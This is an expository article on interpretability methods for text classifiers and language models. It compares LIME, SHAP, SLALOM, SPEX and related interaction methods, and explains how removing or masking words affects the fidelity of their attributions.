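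| Words kept | Classifier | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| "not" | −1 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| "good" | +2 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| "not good" | −2 | −1.25 | +0.75 |

The best additive model is off by 0.75 on every output. This is because adding "not" changes the effect of "good" by 3, and least squares spreads that difference evenly over the four texts.

Researchers often express fidelity as $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio between the surrogate's squared error and the squared error of always guessing the average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. The additive fit above scores 0.74. Its word scores happen to equal the Shapley values that SHAP uses, but SHAP sets the constant to the output for the empty text, which is 0 here. SHAP's predictions are therefore exact for the empty and full texts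 but off by 1.5 for each single word, so its $R^2$ is 0.49.

### Softmax averages, additive models add

Negation is an obvious case of interaction between words, but additivity can fail on simpler texts too. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified transformer can't behave additively in general, even if every word has a fixed meaning. Their proof uses texts that repeat a single token.

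Take the texts "good", "good good" and "good good good". In the first layer, every copy of the token has the same embedding, so every copy has the same query, key and value vector. With $k$ copies, softmax gives each one a share of $1/k$, and the attention head computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

Averaging identical vectors gives the same result for one copy of a token as for a hundred. The residual connection adds the token's own embedding, which doesn't depend on the number of copies $k$ either, so the layer's output vector is the same for every $k$. The next layer therefore also receives identical vectors, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the final log odds. It also holds for text generators, because each token still averages identical vectors.

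If an additive model gives "good" a weight of 2 and has a constant of 0, the three texts must get log odds of 2, 4 and 6. The transformer gives all three the same output, so it cannot be this additive model, whatever weights it has learned. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

The proof requires exact equality on every text up to the maximum length, and it leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Leemann and colleagues argue that this omission hardly matters because, to use the positions, the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. But a network doesn't have to memorise each text. If a head gives all words equal attention, it averages their weights, and multiplying that average by the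 number of words gives the sum. Positional embeddings can provide the number of words, and feed-forward layers can approximate the multiplication over a limited range.

The proof also treats BERT's classification token as an ordinary token. But that token precedes every text, so in practice the inputs for "good" and "good good" are not repetitions of a single token. Adding copies of "good" shrinks the classification token's share of the attention, which gives the model another way to detect length. The theorem therefore rules out exact additivity in a simplified transformer, but a real one could still be close to additive.

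LIME and SHAP don't need the model to be additive everywhere because they fit a new set of scores for each text, much as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve. The standard LIME code also avoids the repeated-word problem because it deletes all copies of a word together. In "good good good" it scores only one word, so an additive model can match the two possible outputs exactly. Experiments are needed to show whether an additive surrogate is good enough near a particular text.

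### Transformers trained on an additive rule

Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the correct answer is additive. They used ten words with fixed weights, including "perfect" (+1.5), "good" (+0.6), "movie" (0) and "worst" (−1.5). Each text contained 15 randomly drawn words on average, and they drew its label using the sum of the weights as the log odds. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on this data, keeping their positional embeddings, and trained simple feed-forward networks for comparison.

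The models then received texts consisting only of the word "perfect", repeated a varying number of times. The feed-forward networks roughly followed the additive rule, while the transformers' output stayed almost constant as the word was repeated. Adding layers didn't help. A four-layer BERT gave log odds of 2.5 for both one "perfect" and two, although the correct values were 1.5 and 3. For "worst", it gave −2.6 for one and −2.5 for two.

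SHAP did not recover the true weight of 1.5 from BERT or GPT-2. It scored each copy of "perfect" too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The models had not learned the additive rule, so these scores aren't evidence that SHAP misrepresented them. If two copies together produce log odds of 2.5 and the empty text produces 0, Shapley's formula must give each copy 1.25. But deleting one copy leaves the log odds at 2.5, so a reader would be wrong to take 1.25 as the effect of deleting it.

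Texts made of one repeated word are also very unlike the training data, in which about one word in twenty was "perfect". Leemann and colleagues also tested 12 transformers on 10,000 texts like those in the training data. They fitted a linear model, with one weight per word, to each transformer's outputs. The linear models' typical error (root mean squared error) was between 0.45 and 0.71 log odds, while the correct log odds in this dataset are typically about 2.4 away from zero. The linear models therefore captured much of the transformers' behaviour on ordinary texts, even though they failed on repetitions.

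### SLALOM: two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages as attention does. They call it SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Each token gets a *value* $v$, which is the log odds when it stands alone, and an *importance* $s$, which determines its share when other tokens are present:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

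Suppose "film" has a value of −1 and an importance of 0, and "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1.

| Text | Share of "film" | Combined share of "great" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1 | – | −1 |
| film great | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| film great great | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The first "great" raises the log odds by 2.19 and the second by only 0.34. Further copies bring the log odds closer to 2 but never past it. An additive model would have to add 2.19 for the second copy as well, which would bring the log odds to 3.39.

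Two numbers per word can also separate properties that a single score mixes together. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance. Alone, it would push the verdict towards positive, but almost any other word overrides it.

A transformer can represent SLALOM exactly with just one attention head, if the head's attention scores equal the importances and its value vectors carry the values. Both scores can also be worked out from the model's outputs, using single-word texts for the values and two-word texts for the importances. In the example, "film" has a value of −1 and "great" has a value of 2. The output for "film great" is 1.19, which is 2.19 above −1, so "great" must have a share of 2.19/3, or 0.73. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, which is the difference between the two importances. Only differences matter, because adding the same number to every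 importance leaves the shares unchanged.

This direct calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues offer two fitting procedures. The faster one runs the model on random pairs of words from the text. The other deletes up to five tokens at a time from the full text and is meant to predict the effects of deletions as accurately as possible.

SLALOM also helps to explain when an additive surrogate will work. If a token has share $\alpha$ and value $v$, removing it changes the log odds by

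$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(F - v)$$

because the other tokens divide its share among themselves. Suppose two tokens have the same value and a share of 0.01 each. Removing both changes the output by only about 1 per cent more than the sum of the two separate changes, so an additive model is nearly right. If they have a share of 0.3 each, the joint change is 75 per cent larger than the sum. By this reasoning, one score per word should work best for a few deletions from a long text in which no word dominates.

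SLALOM also has a limitation, because it averages the words' values and an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. In the "not good" example, the values are −1 for "not" and +2 for "good", but the classifier gives the two words together −2, which no choice of importances can produce. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores individual tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. It models how words compete for attention, which isn't enough to capture negation.

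### Why poor predictions can still give a good ranking

Leemann and colleagues compared fidelity on real reviews by removing up to ten random tokens and using each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The version of SLALOM fitted to deletions had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation. LIME, SHAP and the other methods with one score per token had larger errors than layer-wise relevance propagation, and their errors were similar to one another.

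Some of this advantage may come from the choice of perturbations. SLALOM was fitted to texts with up to five tokens removed, which are much like the test texts, whereas LIME's standard procedure removes anything from one word to the whole text. Fitting an additive model to the same shortened reviews would have separated the effect of the formula from that of the sampling.

SLALOM's lead disappeared in a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored tokens first and measures how far the prediction falls. For this test, Leemann and colleagues combined each token's two numbers into a single score, $v \exp(s)$. The table below shows results for IMDB film reviews, with an average for Yelp restaurant reviews in the last column. Higher values are better.

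| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 | IMDB average | Yelp average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM, fitted to word pairs | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.479 | 0.731 | 0.663 |

On the film reviews, SHAP and the deletion-fitted SLALOM tied on average, and LIME did badly only on GPT-2. On the restaurant reviews, SHAP did best, and the deletion-fitted SLALOM ranked tokens less well than LIME on BERT and DistilBERT, even though it was designed for fidelity.

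These results are compatible because a deletion test depends only on the order of the scores, while fidelity depends on their size. In "not good", SHAP gives "not" a score of −2.5 and "good" a score of +0.5. These scores correctly identify "not" as the word behind the negative verdict, so a deletion test removes it first and finds a large effect. But they predict the effects of deletion poorly. They imply that removing "not" would raise the log odds from −2 to +0.5, but the classifier gives +2. They also imply that removing "good" would lower the log odds to −2.5, but the log odds rise to −1.

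Combining SLALOM's two numbers into one can also reverse the sign of a word's effect. Under SLALOM's formula, giving a token slightly more weight changes the current output $F$ in proportion to $\alpha(v - F)$. In a review with log odds of 1.5, giving more weight to a word with a value of 1 therefore slightly lowers the log odds. The word's combined score, $v \exp(s)$, is still positive because it ignores $F$.

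A good ranking is often enough for deciding which words to inspect. Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM this way to look for weaknesses in a BERT classifier. Among the words with high importance and strongly negative values, they found "somehow", "probably" and "surprised", which aren't criticism in themselves. Four small edits, such as adding some of these words, changed the classification of a positive review to negative while barely changing its content. But predicting what the model would output without a particular word requires the sizes of the scores to be right.

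### Scores for groups of words

Another remedy is to give a score to the interaction itself. For two words $i$ and $j$ added to a set of words $T$, it is the change from adding both minus the changes from adding each alone:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

For "not good" this gives −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3. The classifier's output is then exactly the sum of −1 if "not" is present, +2 if "good" is present, and a further −3 if both are. Shapley's formula splits the −3 interaction equally between the two words, so "not" gets −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. These SHAP scores include the interaction but don't show it separately.

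In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average of $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ over all sets $T$ of the remaining words, and similar formulas exist for larger groups. Other indices use different weights, such as the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights every set equally. Several indices therefore give −3 for the two-word text but can give different values for the same pair in a long review.

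The number of groups is a greater obstacle. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Methods that list every group up to a given size become infeasible even on much shorter texts.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few groups matter and that these are small, usually with fewer than five members. Their surrogate is a sum of Fourier coefficients, one per group of words. Each coefficient enters with a plus or minus sign, depending on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are masked. For "not good", the coefficient of the pair has a size of 0.75, which is exactly the error left by the additive fit. SPEX searches for the large coefficients as follows:

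1. It runs the model on structured sets of masked texts, chosen so that the outputs reveal sums of many coefficients at once. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain words switched between masked and kept. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.
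3. The switches follow an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. SPEX can therefore often identify the group even when smaller coefficients have disturbed some of the signs.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from all the sums and searches the remainder.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which might suggest that the model treats "fails" as a positive word. SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

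They also measured how well each method predicts DistilBERT's output on film reviews with randomly masked words. These are the average $R^2$ values by review length. The second column is for a surrogate that includes every pair of words.

| Words in review | SPEX | All pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | too many to compute | 0.62 | −6.77 |

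Pairs of words account for most of what LIME misses in the shorter reviews. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for other texts, so SHAP's negative numbers are less bad than they look. The test masks about half the words on average, so it is also weak evidence of what happens when a reader removes one or two.

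For text generation, the gain from including interactions varied with the task. Kang and colleagues asked a small Llama model questions whose answers required facts from several articles, and scored whole sentences instead of words. With 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX reached 0.87 and LIME 0.38. In a second task, which required counting or arithmetic over passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached 0.48 and LIME 0.43, so even SPEX left about half of the variation unexplained.

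In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations are flat lists. They can confirm that SPEX found the right text, but not that the model combined it as the interaction scores suggest.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether an interaction between words affected GPT-4o mini's answer to a prompt. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer about 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among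 "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. The result fits the idea that the model recognised the familiar puzzle and gave the usual answer. However, the test used a single prompt and compared changing two words with changing four. Changing only "pulling" and "lever" would have helped to show whether the combination was needed.

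SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs to produce one explanation. ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for the same fidelity. It also relies on the tendency that when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. When one member was removed from the groups with the largest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, on average more than 80 per cent of the resulting groups were also among those with the largest interactions.

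Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX runs the transformer on randomly masked texts, trains a series of small trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, its fidelity was roughly 15 to 25 per cent higher than an additive model's. It was also better at finding words whose removal changes the output, so modelling interactions can help identify important individual words.

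Simulations by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that the method works less well when a large group of words matters but its smaller parts don't. The explanations are also hard to read. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the surrogate's fidelity, but 200 overlapping groups of words don't explain a single prediction simply.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of error in ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' interactions exactly and can then estimate a correction from the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs. Across 54 datasets, including text and images, ProxySHAP came closer to the exact index values than ProxySPEX or an earlier regression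 method.

The correction reliably improved single-word scores. It could make estimates for larger groups worse, because its random error grows quickly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of model runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of parts in the input and $k$ is the size of the largest group. For groups of three in a 300-word review, that means far more than 90,000 runs.

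An interaction index, however accurately estimated, is only as informative as the model outputs used to compute it. In the SPEX experiments on text, those outputs came from passages in which an unknown-word token replaced each masked word. If a model reacts to the replacement tokens themselves, the surrogate will attribute that reaction to the words they replaced, individually or in groups.

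## What happens when words are removed from the input?

LIME and SHAP both need the model's output for texts with words missing, so the user has to choose what the model receives in place of a removed word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies more than two dozen explanation methods by how they remove parts of the input, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. LIME and SHAP summarise the results differently, but the user can combine either with any way of removing words.

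### Ways of removing a word

Suppose the text is "The film was not good" and the word to remove is "not". These are the common options:

| Rule | What the model receives | What the score then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "The film was good" | The difference between the text and a shorter text |
| Mask token | The sentence with a mask token in place of "not" | The effect of knowing which word fills the gap |
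| Unknown-word token | The sentence with a token for words outside the vocabulary | The difference between "not" and an unfamiliar word |
| Sampled replacement | "The film was very good", "The film was really good" and so on | The difference between "not" and other words that could stand there |

Deletion happens to leave a fluent sentence here, but removing more words usually leaves a fragment such as "film not". Deletion also shifts the positions of all later words. A mask token keeps the positions, but BERT learned to treat it as a gap to fill from the context. BERT's original training masked only about 15 per cent of tokens, whereas LIME removes half the words on average. If the unknown-word token replaces the missing words instead, the score partly reflects that token, because it has its own embedding.

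Two further options work inside the model. One sets the removed word's embedding to zero, which gives the model a vector that belongs to no word. The other stops the remaining tokens from attending to the removed one.

### Random words or likely words?

Anyone who samples replacement words must also choose whether to draw them from the whole vocabulary, regardless of context, or only from the words that the context makes likely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

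For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise. It ignores "San", but the two words always occur together in the training texts. For the text "San Francisco", the outputs are approximately as follows.

| | Random replacements | Likely replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word kept | 0 | 0 |
| Only "San" kept | 0 | 1 |
| Only "Francisco" kept | 1 | 1 |
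| Both kept | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "San"** | **0** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of "Francisco"** | **1** | **0.5** |

If removed words are replaced with likely ones, "San" gets half the credit because it reveals that the next word is "Francisco", even though the classifier never uses "San". Random replacements correctly give "San" no credit, but the classifier then has to process texts nobody would write, such as "Tuesday Francisco".

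Chen and colleagues showed the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, so independent replacement gave it a score of zero. Context-based replacement gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with context-based averages but approximated them with independent replacement.

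Chen and colleagues recommend independent replacement for most explanations of a model. In one of their tests, loan applicants could set their highest-scored features to the average value, and their predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from independent replacement. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model the independent score is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. Context-based scores did better in a simulation of finding which 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, where a researcher wants to learn about the genes rather than the model.

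In text, context-based replacement has a further problem if the method removes only one word at a time. If "Francisco" is missing after "San", the likely replacement is "Francisco" itself, so the output doesn't change and the word scores zero. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a published method that replaces each word with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's outputs. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score was close to zero, and it stayed there each of the three times they randomised the classifier's last layer. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time, so the problem affects a large share of words.

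The original evidence for this method came from a deletion test that, like the method itself, used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues repeated the test and again found the method better than three simpler ones. When they deleted words without replacing them, the method came last and plain deletion came first. Each test favoured the method that removed words the same way the test did. Plain deletion also agreed better with the words people had marked as important, and retraining tests showed no advantage for BERT's replacements.

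### How the empty text affects every score

SHAP also needs an output for the text with every word removed, and this one number affects every word's score. In the "not good" example, the classifier's log odds were −1 for "not", +2 for "good", −2 for "not good" and 0 for the empty text. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of its effects in the two possible orders:

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - v(\varnothing)) + (-2 - (-1))\big] = \frac{1 - v(\varnothing)}{2}$$

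Changing only the output for the empty text gives these scores:

| Output for the empty text | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Output for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

"Good" counts as evidence for a positive classification in the first row, as irrelevant in the second and as evidence against it in the third. But the model's outputs for the actual sentence and for the single words don't change between rows.

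In a text of $n$ words, each word comes first in $1/n$ of the possible orders, so raising the output for the empty text by $c$ lowers every SHAP score by $c/n$. In a 20-word review, raising that output by 2 in log odds lowers each score by 0.1. The ranking stays the same, but some slightly positive scores become negative. Using a different replacement token would also change the outputs for partly masked texts, which can change the ranking. LIME hardly depends on the empty text, which has a weight of about 0.0003 under the default settings, but it does depend on the many texts with about half their words missing.

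Sentiment datasets don't include labels for rows of mask tokens, so a model's answer to such an input is largely accidental. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model should at least match that rule, since the rule doesn't use the text at all.

### Texts unlike the training data

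Hooker and colleagues objected to deletion tests because accuracy could drop either because information was lost or because the damaged input was unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection incomplete. Once a model is trained, removing words is clearly what changes its output, so a score based on that change correctly measures how the model responds to the removal.

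Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But if the training data contained nothing like the damaged text, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two models could learn the same things about reviews and still react differently to a row of mask tokens, so their explanations would differ for reasons unrelated to reviews.

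Hase and colleagues tested which ways of removing words disrupt classifiers least. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two tasks, identifying the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between two sentences. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the input tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from how the tokens were removed.

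Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same task, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention. Replacements sampled from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The sampled texts weren't necessarily the strangest, though, because a sampled word carries information of its own, and a normal sentence with the wrong adjective can also mislead a classifier.

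The damage depends on how many words are removed. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered BERT's accuracy by 1 to 5 points on three datasets, while LIME's perturbations lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of the larger drop is expected, since even a person can't reliably classify a review from half its words. Still, the results suggest that strange inputs are a much bigger concern for LIME than for methods that remove a single word.

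Because LIME and SHAP depend on text with words removed, people can also manipulate their explanations. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) notes that someone can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what it relies on.

### Writing fluent replacements

One possible fix is to fill the gaps so that the model always receives normal text. Pham and colleagues tried this with LIME by replacing each removed word with the word BERT predicted as most likely. The resulting explanations did slightly but consistently better in retraining tests, though they agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked.

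Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a large language model for the same purpose. For each text, their method produces 20 rewritten versions as follows:

1. It chooses which words to keep and which to replace. The kept words must stay exactly as they are.
2. For half the versions, it tells the language model to fill the gaps without changing the classifier's original label.
3. For the other half, it tells the language model to fill the gaps so that the label changes. The prompt forbids synonyms for important words, because replacing "terrible" with "poor" would leave the label as it was.
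4. It runs the classifier on all 20 versions and fits an additive model, as LIME does. Versions closer to the original in wording and meaning get more weight.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a word people had marked as important gets a higher score than an unmarked word. A perfect ranking gives an ROC-AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

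| Task | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM | Gain over LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 34% |
| Toxic posts | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 135% |

LIME-LLM's largest gains are over LIME, in comparisons where LIME did far worse than chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would score 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on the toxic posts, better than LIME-LLM on both. Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's results on broken text, but if broken text only added noise, the results should be close to 0.5. Something systematic must also have lowered them, perhaps a mismatch in how the signs of LIME's word scores were read. The gains over SHAP, which did slightly better than chance on all three tasks, are much smaller.

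Comparing explanations with the marked words also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Human annotators marked the words in the toxic posts. For the other two datasets, according to an appendix, a language model proposed the marks and two annotators checked them. That model was an earlier version of Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replacements in the main experiment. The two models may tend to treat the same words as important, which would favour LIME-LLM in the comparison.

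The rewriting can introduce such opinions into the explanation. The method favors replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, with words meant to reverse the label. If "a dull film" becomes "a gripping film", almost any sentiment classifier will change its prediction, and "dull" will get a high score. That score reflects the effect of swapping "dull" for "gripping", whereas LIME's standard score reflects the effect of removing "dull". If a classifier relied on a shortcut, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example, a language model instructed to change the topic from atheism to Christianity would probably leave that word in place. The explanation could then miss the shortcut and still agree well with human marks.

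The score also depended on the language model. On film reviews, with the same classifier, the method scored 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Twenty versions are also very few for this kind of fit. A 20-word sentence needs 20 coefficients, so the result depends strongly on the penalty that keeps coefficients small. Fluent text solves the problem of strange inputs, but a fair test of this method would need classifiers with planted shortcuts, where the features the classifier uses differ from those people consider important.

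### Training the model on masked text

The other main repair is to train the model on masked texts as well as intact ones. Hase and colleagues added a damaged copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of its tokens kept. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on damaged texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the method used to remove the words then made little difference.

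LIME's comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after removing the highest-scored words, was lower for the retrained models on all five datasets in the main comparison. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the fact that text with words removed is strange to an ordinary model, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A retrained model may also use the words differently, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

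*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* extends this training to any amount of masking. Half of each training batch stays intact, and the other half has anything from none to all of its tokens masked. RoBERTa kept its usual accuracy on 16 datasets but needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. On film reviews, scores from masking one token at a time did much better in the masking test than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. The test itself masks tokens, so the comparison favours scores that come from masking. The comparison also doesn't show how much the special training improved any method, because the test isn't valid for a model without that training.

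Training on masked text also changes what the scores mean. A model trained to predict the label from partly masked text does best if it averages over the words that could fill the gaps, so it learns to use the context, as in the "San Francisco" example with likely replacements. After such training, the classifier would output 1 for "San" followed by a mask token, and SHAP would give "San" half the credit. That score would be accurate for the new model, which does use "San" when "Francisco" is hidden. But the model might still ignore "San" when both words are present, and people want to understand its predictions on complete texts.

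Most text generators are trained only to predict the next token, on text without mask tokens. Even so, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in large language models' prompts with mask tokens and assumes that this creates no out-of-distribution artefacts. The results of Hase and colleagues make that assumption doubtful even for fine-tuned BERT models, whose original training included mask tokens.

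A text generator can be trained with masking from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that learns by restoring masked tokens. They require any change used to explain a model to be of a kind the model was trained on, a condition they call *validity*. For Steerling-8B, replacing a prompt token with a mask token meets this condition. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the design doesn't seem to reduce ability much.

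Steerling-8B, however, uses integrated gradients for its input scores. This method moves in small steps from the embedding of the mask token to the embedding of the actual word and adds up the gradients along the way. Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on the states along this path, but strictly, it was trained only on the two ends, and never on a vector that is 30 per cent mask token and 70 per cent word. Their interpretability metrics also concern a different part of the model, which links its outputs to human-readable concepts, so they don't show that the input scores are faithful.

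People who can't retrain a model can try to correct its outputs instead. Sridhar and colleagues observed that damaged inputs often push a model towards one particular class. In one example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the model's prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, fits a linear correction to the model's output scores so that its predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact inputs as often as possible. It works best with a separate correction for each level of damage.

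MCal reduced the bias towards one class in models for images, text and tables, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering medical questions. It takes little compute because it leaves the model unchanged. But the correction depends only on the output scores and how much of the input was removed, so it can't fix an error specific to one text. Its target is also the original prediction, even if the missing word was the reason for that prediction. If "not" is removed from "The film was not good", the target is still "negative". Sridhar and colleagues showed improved LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans, where the highest-scored regions better preserved the model's original confidence after the correction.

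## Do the Shapley axioms make SHAP's answers correct?

The main theoretical argument for SHAP is that Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, called *axioms*. This uniqueness result is about how to divide a coalition function's output among the words. It doesn't guarantee that the scores answer the questions people ask about a model, and several papers construct models for which the scores are misleading.

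### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Write $\phi_i(v)$ for the score of word $i$ under the coalition function $v$, and $N$ for all the words in the text. The axioms are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text, so $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry:** two words with the same effect in every context get the same score. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
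- **Null player:** a word that never changes the output gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- **Additivity:** if one coalition function is the sum of two others, so are its scores, and $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves uniqueness by breaking a coalition function into simple pieces. Each piece adds a fixed amount $c$ only when all the words in a certain group are present. Words outside the group never affect that piece, so they get zero. The $k$ words inside are interchangeable, so each gets $c/k$. By additivity, a word's total is the sum of what it gets from each piece. This is why the two words in "not good" must share their interaction of −3 equally.

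Dropping an axiom allows other answers. Without symmetry, one could always add "good" before "not", which gives "good" +2 and "not" −4. Without additivity, one could divide the total of −2 equally between the two words. Lundberg and Lee used a different list of axioms and mistakenly wrote that it made symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) proves the theorem in full with symmetry restored. The mistake doesn't affect SHAP's formula.

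The theorem takes the coalition function $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms therefore describe $v$, which need not share the model's properties. In the "San Francisco" example, the classifier ignored "San", but "San" still got half the credit when removed words were replaced with likely ones. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because "San" does change $v$.

One can avoid this by replacing removed features with values from a fixed reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley, and prove in a separate theorem that it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. But if one of those axioms is exchanged for another, the only method that satisfies them is integrated gradients, which can give a different answer. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Baseline Shapley divides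 the output of 216 into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

The user must also choose which form of the model's output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between probability, log odds and the final decision can change the signs of the scores and which feature ranks as most important.

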